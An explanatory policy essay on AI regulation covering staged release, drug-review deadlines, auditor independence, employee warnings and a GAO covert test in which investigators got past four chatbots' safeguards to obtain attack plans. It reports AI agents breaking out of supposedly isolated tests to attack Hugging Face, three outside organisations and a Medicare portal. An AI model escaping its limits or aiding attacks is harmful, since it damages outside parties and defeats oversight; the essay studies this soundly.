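A developer could run such a trial without being told to. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), which has not been peer reviewed, explains why a developer might run the wrong one. In the paper's model, developers expect less harm than the rest of society does. Both sides are uncertain and honestly disagree, and both see the results of any trial.

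Under the recommended rule, the regulator first either allows immediate release or requires a trial with a limited number of users. If it requires a trial, it then uses the results to decide whether the developer may release the system to everyone or must withdraw it.

Economists would more often suggest a tax equal to the harm a product causes other people. Suppose each user brings a developer 10 units of revenue. The regulator expects each user to cause 15 units of harm to others, and the developer expects 4. If the government charges the tax after the harm occurs, the developer expects to pay 4 and keep 6 per user, so it releases the system. The tax matches the actual harm, but it doesn't deter a developer that doesn't expect that harm. A developer also cannot fully pay for a disaster that costs more than its total assets.

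Charging the regulator's own estimate of 15 in advance would stop a full release, but it would not produce a trial of the right size. An optimistic developer expects the trial to go well and lead to a profitable release, so it values the trial more than the regulator does and wants to include more people. To correct this, the tax would have to depend on what the developer privately believes, and a developer could lower its bill by pretending to be pessimistic. A single tax rate for all developers makes some trials too big and others too small.

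Even a modest disagreement can make a large difference to the size of the trial. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that a trial with *m* users produces an answer with probability (*m*/*k*)<sup>*a*</sup>. Here *k* is the number of users that guarantees an answer, and *a* is below 1, so the earliest users teach the most. If *N* is the whole population and *R* is the expected future gain from the information, per person, divided by the net harm of adding one person to the trial, the best size is:

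*m* = *k* × (*aRN*/*k*)<sup>1/(1−*a*)</sup>, up to a maximum of *k*

In a population of a million, with a *k* of 100,000 and an *a* of one half, a regulator that puts *R* at 0.04 wants a trial with 4,000 users, which has a 20% chance of producing an answer. A developer that puts *R* at 0.08 wants 16,000 users. The regulator can set a limit of 4,000 without knowing what the developer thinks.

Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently abrupt tax could have the same effect, for instance one that took all the revenue from a trial of the wrong size. Such a tax would amount to a limit on the trial's size, so their result favours fixing the size of the trial over adjusting its price.

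The paper measures success by society's beliefs and assumes the regulator shares them. If the developer's estimate of the harm is more accurate, the rule enforces the regulator's mistaken estimate. This is a serious limitation when the evidence is ambiguous.

The rule also depends on being able to reverse the release. Guerreiro and colleagues deal with irreversible release by ignoring the second period, which leaves only a yes-or-no choice. That seems too strict, because in Gans's version a partial release can still be useful when only those who took part are stuck with the result. But it fits one important case, the publication of a model's weights. Anyone can keep a copy of published weights, so giving them to even a small public group may amount to full release. A company that runs a model on its own computers can instead switch it off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

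### Partial approval without learning

A regulator may favour partial release even when it expects to learn nothing. Malladi (2020), in *Judged in Hindsight*, describes a regulator that cannot assign a probability to danger and knows that critics will judge its decision once the truth is known. The regulator tries to minimise the worst criticism it could face.

Suppose the system could do at most 30 units of harm or 20 units of good. If the regulator approves it for a share *y* of the market, critics can blame the regulator for 30*y* units of harm if the system is dangerous, and for 20(1 − *y*) units of lost good if it is safe. The regulator minimizes the larger of these by making them equal, which means approving the system for *y* = 20/(20 + 30), or 40% of the market.

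| Share of the market approved | Regret if dangerous | Regret if safe | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 40% | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| All | 30 | 0 | 30 |

A regulator that must choose between full approval and refusal refuses, because the worst criticism it could face is 20 for refusal and 30 for full approval. If critics notice only half of any harm, the worst criticism for full approval falls to 15, and the regulator approves, although the system could still do 30 units of harm. If partial approval is possible, the same change raises the approved share from 40% to 57%.

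The share can also represent time, with a long delay counting as a small share. In Malladi's basic model, the truth comes out at the same time whatever the regulator does, perhaps because another country has approved the product. The regulator therefore learns nothing by delaying, but does so anyway to protect itself. A regulator with a definite estimate of the danger would not do this. If the system was worth giving to 40% of the market, it would be worth giving to everyone, unless the regulator could learn something from the first group.

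Malladi points out that FDA reviews have taken anywhere from a week to 82 months after a company submitted all its evidence, and that the agency approved nearly all the drugs that got that far. A regulator protecting itself could produce this pattern, but some applications are much harder to evaluate than others, and reviewers may have been learning from the evidence they already had. Self-protection and a real trial can look the same from outside, so it helps to know whether the regulator said beforehand what it would measure and which results would make it stop.

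### What hurried drug reviews show

If time helps a regulator find danger, hurried reviews should let through more bad products. The 1992 fee law created a natural test of this, because the FDA agreed to review deadlines in return for fees from drug companies. The average review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. By 2008 the agency promised to decide 90% of new drug applications within ten months.

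In March 2008, Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study of these deadlines in the New England Journal of Medicine. They counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if it later left the market or received a "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious label warning. Drugs approved shortly before a deadline had a 14% chance of such a problem, compared with 3% for other drugs.

The FDA said it could not reproduce these numbers. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported that an FDA official also said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. But the study put only 88 of 314 drugs in the deadline group, so the two sides may have sorted the drugs differently.

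Carpenter corrected the study in July. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives new figures of 15% for the 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% for the other 226. He admitted leaving out four or five black box warnings, and said that the FDA's records had missed many too. The gap between the groups barely changed, but the ratio fell from nearly five to three. A few missing warnings had such a large effect on the ratio because the percentages correspond to only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second.

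A larger follow-up, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), found that decisions cluster before deadlines and again linked the deadlines to safety problems. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the data contained clear errors and that the analysis left out other obvious differences between the drugs. When they corrected for both, the link was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli was an FDA economist during the 2008 dispute, so he had some stake in the answer, but the criticism could still be right.

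Informal deadlines provide better evidence. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that regulators around the world approve more drugs in December, at the end of each month and before major national holidays. Drugs approved at those times are associated with more hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths, particularly the drugs that regulators rushed most. These dates have no obvious connection with how dangerous a drug is, so the pattern is harder to explain by differences between the drugs, though companies may still time their applications around the calendar. In a summary published by the Cato Institute under the same title, Cohen, Gurun and Li suggest spreading approvals more evenly over the year, or holding back some of the drugs approved in busy periods for further review.

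Carpenter and Ting found that faster review after 1992 came with fewer mistaken approvals, which seems to contradict the evidence above. Both findings could be true if having more reviewers made the average review quicker without making it careless, while staff still hurried in the last weeks before a deadline. None of these studies shows what a reviewer would have found with two more months. But they give reason to worry about a fixed period for testing AI models, such as the 30 days of early access under EO 14409, if time runs out before the tests are finished.

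### What developers learned from staged release in 2026

Guerreiro and colleagues say that their suggestion that firms would hold a product back to learn about its risks to society first struck people as implausible. They cite Project Glasswing, the restricted release of Claude Mythos that Anthropic announced in April 2026, as a real example.

Besides learning about the model, Anthropic wanted the vetted organisations to repair important systems. This kind of restricted access can limit harm even if nobody learns anything new, provided the organisations finish the repairs before attackers get an equally capable model.

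During the restricted stage, the dispute over which organisations had the model exposed a problem with the vetting. But the vetted users could not test the filters that would protect the public, because their version of Mythos 5 came without them. The public could use a model with those filters only once Fable 5 was released, and Amazon bypassed them within days. Each stage provided much less information about the next stage than about its own product and the people involved.

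OpenAI limited what GPT-6 Astra could do more than it delayed the model's release. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it rated the model "Critical" for cyber risk, the first of its models to reach that level. It began releasing the model to selected organisations on 3 September and planned to open it to paying ChatGPT users over the following days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full abilities.

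A gap of a few days between stages can reveal only frequent problems. Suppose 500 organisations use the model for five days without a serious incident. By the 3/*n* rule, those 2,500 days of use exclude only rates above about one incident per 830 days of use. At that rate, 10,000 organisations would together have about 12 incidents a day.

Withholding the strongest functions is more valuable because it limits the harm for as long as the restriction lasts. It also separates two questions that a single release would mix together, since testers can find out what the model can do while the public version shows how well its refusals hold. But if the refusals fail, the public gets some of the restricted abilities without anyone deciding to release them.

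Neither release followed the rule that Guerreiro and colleagues recommend, in which a regulator sets the size of the trial and decides what happens afterwards. No American regulator had to approve the move from one stage to the next. A developer can widen access because the results were good or because a competitor has just released something, and outsiders will find it hard to tell which unless the developer has published the conditions for wider access in advance.

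### What a trial can miss

Some harms take longer to appear than any practical trial lasts. If a harm emerges six months after people start using a system, a three-month trial will miss it however many people take part. Merck sold the drug Vioxx for about five years before withdrawing it. Guerreiro and colleagues allow for this in their model by letting the effects during the trial differ from the lasting ones, so a trial reduces uncertainty without removing it.

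Harm during a trial can also go unnoticed. A 30-day trial that began on the day of the Medicare breach would probably have ended with no harm recorded, and a longer trial would have helped only if someone had checked the logs.

A trial may also miss deliberate misuse, because developers choose early users they trust, and a hospital or bank is unlikely to attempt what a criminal would. The trial can show whether the system makes dangerous mistakes for honest users, but to learn how others could misuse it, the developer has to pay people to attack it. Even then, a criminal who has found a weakness has good reason to keep quiet about it until the system is available to everyone.

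Releases by rivals also reduce the value of delay. Suppose a regulator holds a model back for six months, and after two months a foreign company releases one that is just as useful to criminals. The delay has then prevented only two months of misuse, while honest users who cannot switch to the foreign model lose six months of benefit. This objection is strongest for abilities that several developers are about to reach. It is weaker for faults in one company's product, such as an agent that ignores its instructions, because a rival's release doesn't spread that fault. Even a two-month delay may give defenders enough time to repair their most important systems.

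The benefits lost to delay include those of products that are never made. Gans cites a study that found patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. Patents are a rough measure, and some of the missing implants might have been harmful. Still, a developer that expects every model to spend a year in trials may decide not to build some of them. A comparison of the models that reach the regulator will not include that loss.

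### Harm before release

All these models of adoption assume that a system does no harm until somebody outside the company uses it, but that assumption failed in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability that was supposed to be isolated. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly. The agent that entered the Medicare portal in June was also working inside OpenAI.

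The harm did not depend on public access to the model in any of these cases. The break-ins would still have happened if a regulator had delayed the release by a year. Delay might even have made them more likely, since a developer that cannot sell a system can keep testing it and using it internally.

More testing does not always solve this, because a test under realistic conditions can cause the harm it is meant to measure. If the true failure rate is one in 10,000, the 30,000 trials needed to test for it will produce three failures on average. Those failures are harmless if they are wrong answers in a laboratory, but if each one is an agent breaking into another company's computers, the test does real damage before anyone decides whether to release the system.

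To reduce that risk, a developer can also stage a model's access inside the company. It can run a new model without internet access first, then with a few tools and close monitoring, and connect it to real systems only after it has behaved well under tighter limits. The early stages are less realistic, since a model may act differently when it can't reach outside systems. A regulator that wanted to require this would have to step in when the developer first gives the model the means to act outside the laboratory, well before the last 30 days.

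## Whether outside scrutiny corrects the regulator

Even with good information and enough time, a regulator can misread the evidence or give in to pressure. Outsiders such as auditors, the developer's employees, rival companies, reporters and legislative investigators may then catch the mistake. Supporters of outside scrutiny also expect it to make regulatory capture harder, since officials who favour a developer would have to defend their decisions to people who owe the developer nothing. Sceptics expect it to make officials concentrate on what outsiders can see and neglect dangers that attract no attention.

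### How much a second reviewer helps

The political scientist Martin Landau argued in 1969 that overlap between agencies, which governments usually treat as waste, can make government more reliable. A second braking circuit makes a car safer in the same way, because the two circuits seldom fail at once.

Larry Heimann later applied this idea to NASA and the loss of the shuttle Challenger. He stressed that the benefit depends on how an organisation combines its reviewers' judgements. If every reviewer has to approve, fewer dangerous proposals get through, but so do fewer good ones. If one approval is enough, more of both get through.

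Take two independent reviewers who are each as accurate as the test in the worked example, so each misses 20% of dangerous systems and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. If both must clear a system, a dangerous one gets through only when both miss it, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. A safe system now has to avoid two wrongful flags, so the share blocked rises to 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%. The losses below again count each mistaken approval as 50 and each mistaken refusal as 1:

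| Rule | Dangerous systems cleared | Safe systems blocked | Loss per 1,000 systems if 5% are dangerous | Loss per 1,000 systems if 1% are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 20% | 10% | 595 | 199 |
| Both must clear | 4% | 19% | 281 | 208 |
| Either can clear | 36% | 1% | 910 | 190 |

Giving a second reviewer a veto cuts the loss by more than half if 5% of systems are dangerous. If only 1% are, the veto slightly increases the loss, and the regulator would do better to let either reviewer clear a system alone.

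A second reviewer, like a second test, helps only if its errors are at least partly independent of the first's. If both reviewers rely on the same incomplete file from the developer and always err together, the second catches nothing that the first missed. If they share their errors half the time and err independently otherwise, together they miss 12% of dangerous systems.

Reviewers may also work less hard when they know that someone else is checking, a problem Michael Ting analysed in 2003. If two reviewers rely on each other so much that each misses 45% of dangerous systems, together they miss about 20%, which is no better than one careful reviewer who misses 20%. Ting found that a second agency helps most when neither agency shares the goals of the politicians it serves, so the case for adding a second agency is stronger if the first may be captured.

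Rival developers are unlikely to have all the same blind spots. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* describes how the two companies tested each other's models in August 2025. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 complied with dangerous requests with little resistance. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models were easier to manipulate in some ways than its own. Each company may already have known about its own faults, and each could gain from making the other look bad. But a competitor can find what official testers missed, as Amazon did when its researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards.

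### Auditors chosen by the developer

Illinois is the first American state to require frontier developers to hire independent auditors (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026. It covers frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Annual audits start in January 2028, a year after the law takes effect (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The law also sets rules on what auditors can see and on publishing their results (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

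These audits check whether a developer has complied with the law. An auditor could discover that a developer had skipped a test it promised to run, which an official reading only the developer's report would probably miss. But the developer writes the safety framework it must follow, so it could pass by keeping weak promises. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor would first have had to decide what OpenAI's ambiguous wording required.

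Two California bills from 2025 dealt with AI auditors. SB 813, as introduced, would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models and given the developers of certified models some protection against lawsuits. That protection would have given developers a reason to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way for people to report misconduct by auditors.

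A developer that can choose its auditor may be able to undo the benefit of a second review. If it can consult two auditors and show the regulator only the more favorable report, 36% of dangerous systems pass, the same share as when either reviewer can clear a system. With three auditors, 49% pass. A law could prevent this by making developers disclose every auditor they have hired.

The White House accord on AI lets each company choose its own auditor. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed it on 29 September 2026, and it creates no new legal duties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight: technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports. The accord does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method.

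Some auditors may start work before the company has settled the standards they are supposed to check. CNA reported that the companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for their internal controls in place, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo et al., 2013) reports an experiment suggesting that how auditors are chosen and paid strongly affects whether they report truthfully. It covered 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, which normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and sent other inspectors to repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants they audited reduced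 their pollution.

The researchers changed several things at once, so the result does not show how much of the effect came from payment alone. A pollution reading is also easier to repeat than a judgement that a model is safe. Even so, a government could copy most of the design for AI by collecting fees from developers and assigning the auditors itself.

### Evaluators with closer access

Dario Amodei proposed closer scrutiny in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. These evaluators could see how a company uses a model long before its release. With access to the right logs, they might have found the Medicare breach before OpenAI went looking for it.

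But evaluators who work beside a developer's staff every day may come to share their outlook, and a company that lets evaluators in voluntarily can send them away. Close access also does not guarantee that evaluators will understand the model. Nat Purser works for the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits of frontier developers. She told AP for *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that more powerful models are harder to oversee because it is harder to understand why they act as they do.

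Under EO 14409, the director of the NSA both sets and applies the threshold, so no outside expert is in a position to catch a mistake. The Federation of American Scientists wants assessors who take no money from developers, and proposes using federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already have secure buildings and specialist staff, and their contracts restrict work for anyone else. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

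This arrangement would protect the assessors from developers better than from the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the centres. A centre that depended on the department for funding might have found it hard to contradict officials about Anthropic in 2026, when the department and the company were in open conflict.

Governments sometimes do the auditing themselves. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries to see when this happens. They divided an audit into designing it, collecting evidence and judging that evidence. Government inspectors are heavily involved in all three steps of aircraft audits. For radio devices, private firms collect and judge the evidence, and officials oversee the firms.

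Public bodies tended to do more of the checking when an accident could badly hurt outsiders, when the risks were uncertain, when claims were expensive to verify and when the information was sensitive. All four conditions apply to frontier AI, so Stein and colleagues recommend that governments run the most safety-critical tests themselves, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private firms, supervised by public bodies, could check a developer's management and security and run tests that need only the model's answers.

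Stein and colleagues compared who does the auditing in each industry, but they did not measure how well any of the regimes worked. Aviation is their main example of heavy public involvement, yet the FAA left much of the 737 MAX review to Boeing's own employees. Public auditing also needs staff, possibly hundreds of people in a jurisdiction as large as the United States. If each employee cost $200,000 a year, CAISI's entire $10 million budget would pay for 50 people.

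### Warnings from employees

An employee can tell a regulator where to look. An engineer who had noticed the Medicare breach could have described it in an email, and officials would not have needed to search OpenAI's logs, which they lacked the resources to do.

Employees need some protection before they will risk criticising their employer. Until May 2024 OpenAI asked people leaving the company to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after the news site Vox reported it.

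California's SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or managers who can act on it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The law mainly protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks, so an engineer who comes across a problem by chance may not qualify. It also does not cover leaks to the press, and the public learned through such a leak that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki. The Illinois law also provides for confidential reporting channels, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

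A warning does little good if it does not reach the person making the decision. On 27 January 1986, the night before Challenger's last launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C). They feared that cold would stop the boosters' rubber seals from working. NASA officials challenged the advice, and the company's managers withdrew it. The shuttle launched at about 36°F (2°C), a seal failed, and all seven astronauts died.

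A presidential commission found that the officials who made the final decision had not known about the engineers' advice or their continuing opposition. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, testified that the usual burden of proof was reversed that night, so he and his colleagues had to prove the launch was unsafe. NASA had several levels of review, but officials at a lower level did not pass the most important evidence to the top.

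The company later demoted Allan McDonald, a manager who had opposed the launch and told the commission about the argument. After a member of Congress proposed barring the company from NASA contracts, it put McDonald in charge of redesigning the boosters. Outside pressure protected him, but only after the disaster had made him well known.

Challenger is memorable because the engineers were right, but sincere warnings can also be wrong. Suppose a developer has 1,000 employees, and each has a one in 200 chance of wrongly believing that a safe model is too dangerous to release. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them objects is over 99%. A regulator that halted every model after a single warning would therefore halt nearly all of them. Regulators have to investigate the evidence behind a warning, which again takes staff.

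### The covert test of four chatbots

On 18 November 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, published the results of a covert test of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat from New Hampshire, had asked the GAO to find out how people could misuse commercial AI. The GAO also produced the review of drug labels that Carpenter and Ting used, when it was called the General Accounting Office.

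In spring 2026 GAO's investigators posed as attackers without telling the developers. According to MeriTalk (2026), they randomly assigned two chatbots to a mass-casualty scenario and two to an economic-damage scenario. The safeguards on all four chatbots reacted, for example by refusing requests, but the investigators got past them and obtained plans from each within 12 hours. After consulting experts, GAO judged the plans largely viable, although they contained some errors.

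A test like GAO's gives the public information that it doesn't get from CAISI, which needs the developers' cooperation and has stopped publishing its research. GAO needed nobody's permission and reports to Congress. It also tested finished products with their safeguards on, as an ordinary criminal would encounter them.

GAO agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and could not compare the chatbots with each other. The small number of trials matters less for the claim that the safeguards can fail, because one successful attempt is enough to show that they can. If the four attempts were comparable and independent, four successes would rule out a success rate below about 47% by the convention used earlier, since a 47% success rate would produce four successes in a row only about 5% of the time.

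The test is much weaker evidence of how far the chatbots would help a real attacker. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026) reports that GAO called the details "not novel" and said many were on the internet, but also said AI had produced in hours plans that could have taken weeks or months. GAO did not measure the time saved, saying this was outside the scope of its work. No second group of investigators tried the same task with an ordinary search engine, whereas the biology trial had a comparison group without AI.

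The investigators also assembled the plans themselves, combining the chatbots' answers with outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI complained that the report did not consistently separate these contributions, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). GAO replied that its purpose was to examine how people could use commercial AI maliciously. That describes its task fairly, but a regulator deciding whether to withdraw a chatbot would also need to know how much the chatbot had added.

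All four companies said they had improved their products since the test. OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 responses on its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and reported more refusals and safer answers, but nobody outside the company has verified this. Hassan pointed out to NHPR (*Hassan says AI regulation, investigating tech outages will be top priorities*, 2026) that older models were still available.

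FedScoop reported in *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) that one company had given GAO a breakdown of the responses to more than 300 prompts. About a third were harmless answers, a third were refusals, and a third were less dangerous than the investigators wanted. GAO's Kevin Walsh replied that the investigators had still got what they wanted. Both points can be true, because a safeguard that stops 99% of dangerous requests will probably still let through at least one of 300.

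### What Congress is considering

Hassan will chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January, when Democrats take control of Congress. She plans early hearings on AI and wants to bar companies from releasing a model until they have shown that its safeguards prevent this kind of misuse. She also wants companies to report to the police anyone who attempts it.

Her proposal would place the burden of proof on developers. If it required safeguards that no skilled investigator could defeat in 12 hours, it would have kept all four chatbots off the market and denied users their benefits. A workable law would have to limit how much a system may help an attacker, and GAO's test provides little basis for setting that limit.

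Other members of Congress have drafted broader bills, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. They differ in who would do the testing:

| Bill | Who would test models | Main power or limit |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Tests before internal use as well as release, but most measures start only after 18 months |
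| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Developers need approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Stein and colleagues recommend for the most dangerous risks, and is the only one of the three that would put government testers inside a company before the company starts using a model itself. At the start of December it was still a discussion draft, and AP reported that there was no clear consensus on which ideas would survive.

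Congress can make its work harder for outsiders to check by meeting in private. In 2023, Senator Chuck Schumer held nine closed forums on AI with technology executives and others. Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg, who campaign on AI policy, write in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) that neither the press nor the public could assess what the executives claimed. They partly blame this secrecy for the failure of later AI bills, while Schumer blamed Republicans for abandoning negotiations. Whatever their effect on the bills, the forums left the executives' claims without public challenge.

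### When scrutiny makes decisions worse

Public criticism changes an official's incentives, and the change can go in either direction. In the earlier example, a self-protective official who was blamed for all of the delay but only a fifth of the harm approved systems with up to a 9% chance of danger. If reporters expose the rest of the harm, that limit falls to 2%, the limit the public would want.

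Now suppose people noticed at first only a tenth of the harm and a tenth of the benefit lost to mistaken refusals. The official's limit was already 2%. If reporters expose all the harm but no more of the lost benefit, the limit falls to 0.2%, and the official starts refusing systems the public should want.

Public opinion in the United States currently favours caution. In an AP-NORC poll in September 2026, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, and the campaign group Irreplaceable has since begun calling for a halt to all frontier development. Officials who respond to this opinion will make fewer mistaken approvals and probably more mistaken refusals. Outsiders can press officials to be less cautious, as the security specialists did over Fable 5, but they need to know what benefits the public is losing.

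Public attention can also draw staff away from less visible dangers. Suppose that among 1,000 models, 25 could help attackers plan violence and another 25 could secretly sabotage computer systems. A regulator that divides its effort evenly catches 80% of each group and misses ten models in total. After a scandal about attack planning, it moves staff and catches 90% of the first group but only 50% of the second. It now misses 15 models on average, but people who judge it only on attack planning would think it had improved, because its misses in that group fall from 5 to 2.5.

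Publishing too much about a fault can help people exploit it. GAO withheld its prompts and techniques and did not say which chatbot had given which result. This made its work safer to publish but harder for independent specialists to check. OpenAI could still replay the requests, so a developer can repair a fault without the public learning how to exploit it. A regulator could also give the full record to a few outside experts with security clearance, who could then say publicly whether the evidence supported the conclusion.

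### Errors that nobody notices

Outsiders can criticise only what they can see. GAO could test chatbots already on sale, but it could not have tested an unreleased model. Its results came out at least five months after the tests, by which time some of the companies had newer models. Outsiders are also unlikely to notice a breach like the Medicare one, or a good model that a regulator quietly delayed.

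Two reviewers can nevertheless estimate how many faults they have both missed. Suppose one finds 20 faults in a model and the other finds 15, including 10 that the first also found. The second reviewer has then found half of the faults that the first one found. If the second reviewer is equally good at finding the others, 15 is about half of the total, so the model has about 30 faults. Together the reviewers have found 25, which leaves about five that neither has found.

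A regulator can estimate how many faults in an AI system remain undiscovered by having two reviewers search for them and comparing how many each found with how many both found. Biologists estimate the size of animal populations in the same way. The estimate depends on the reviewers searching independently. If both try the same familiar attacks, they will find many of the same faults, and the estimate of what remains will be too low. The regulator therefore has to choose reviewers with different methods and keep them from seeing each other's results until both have finished.
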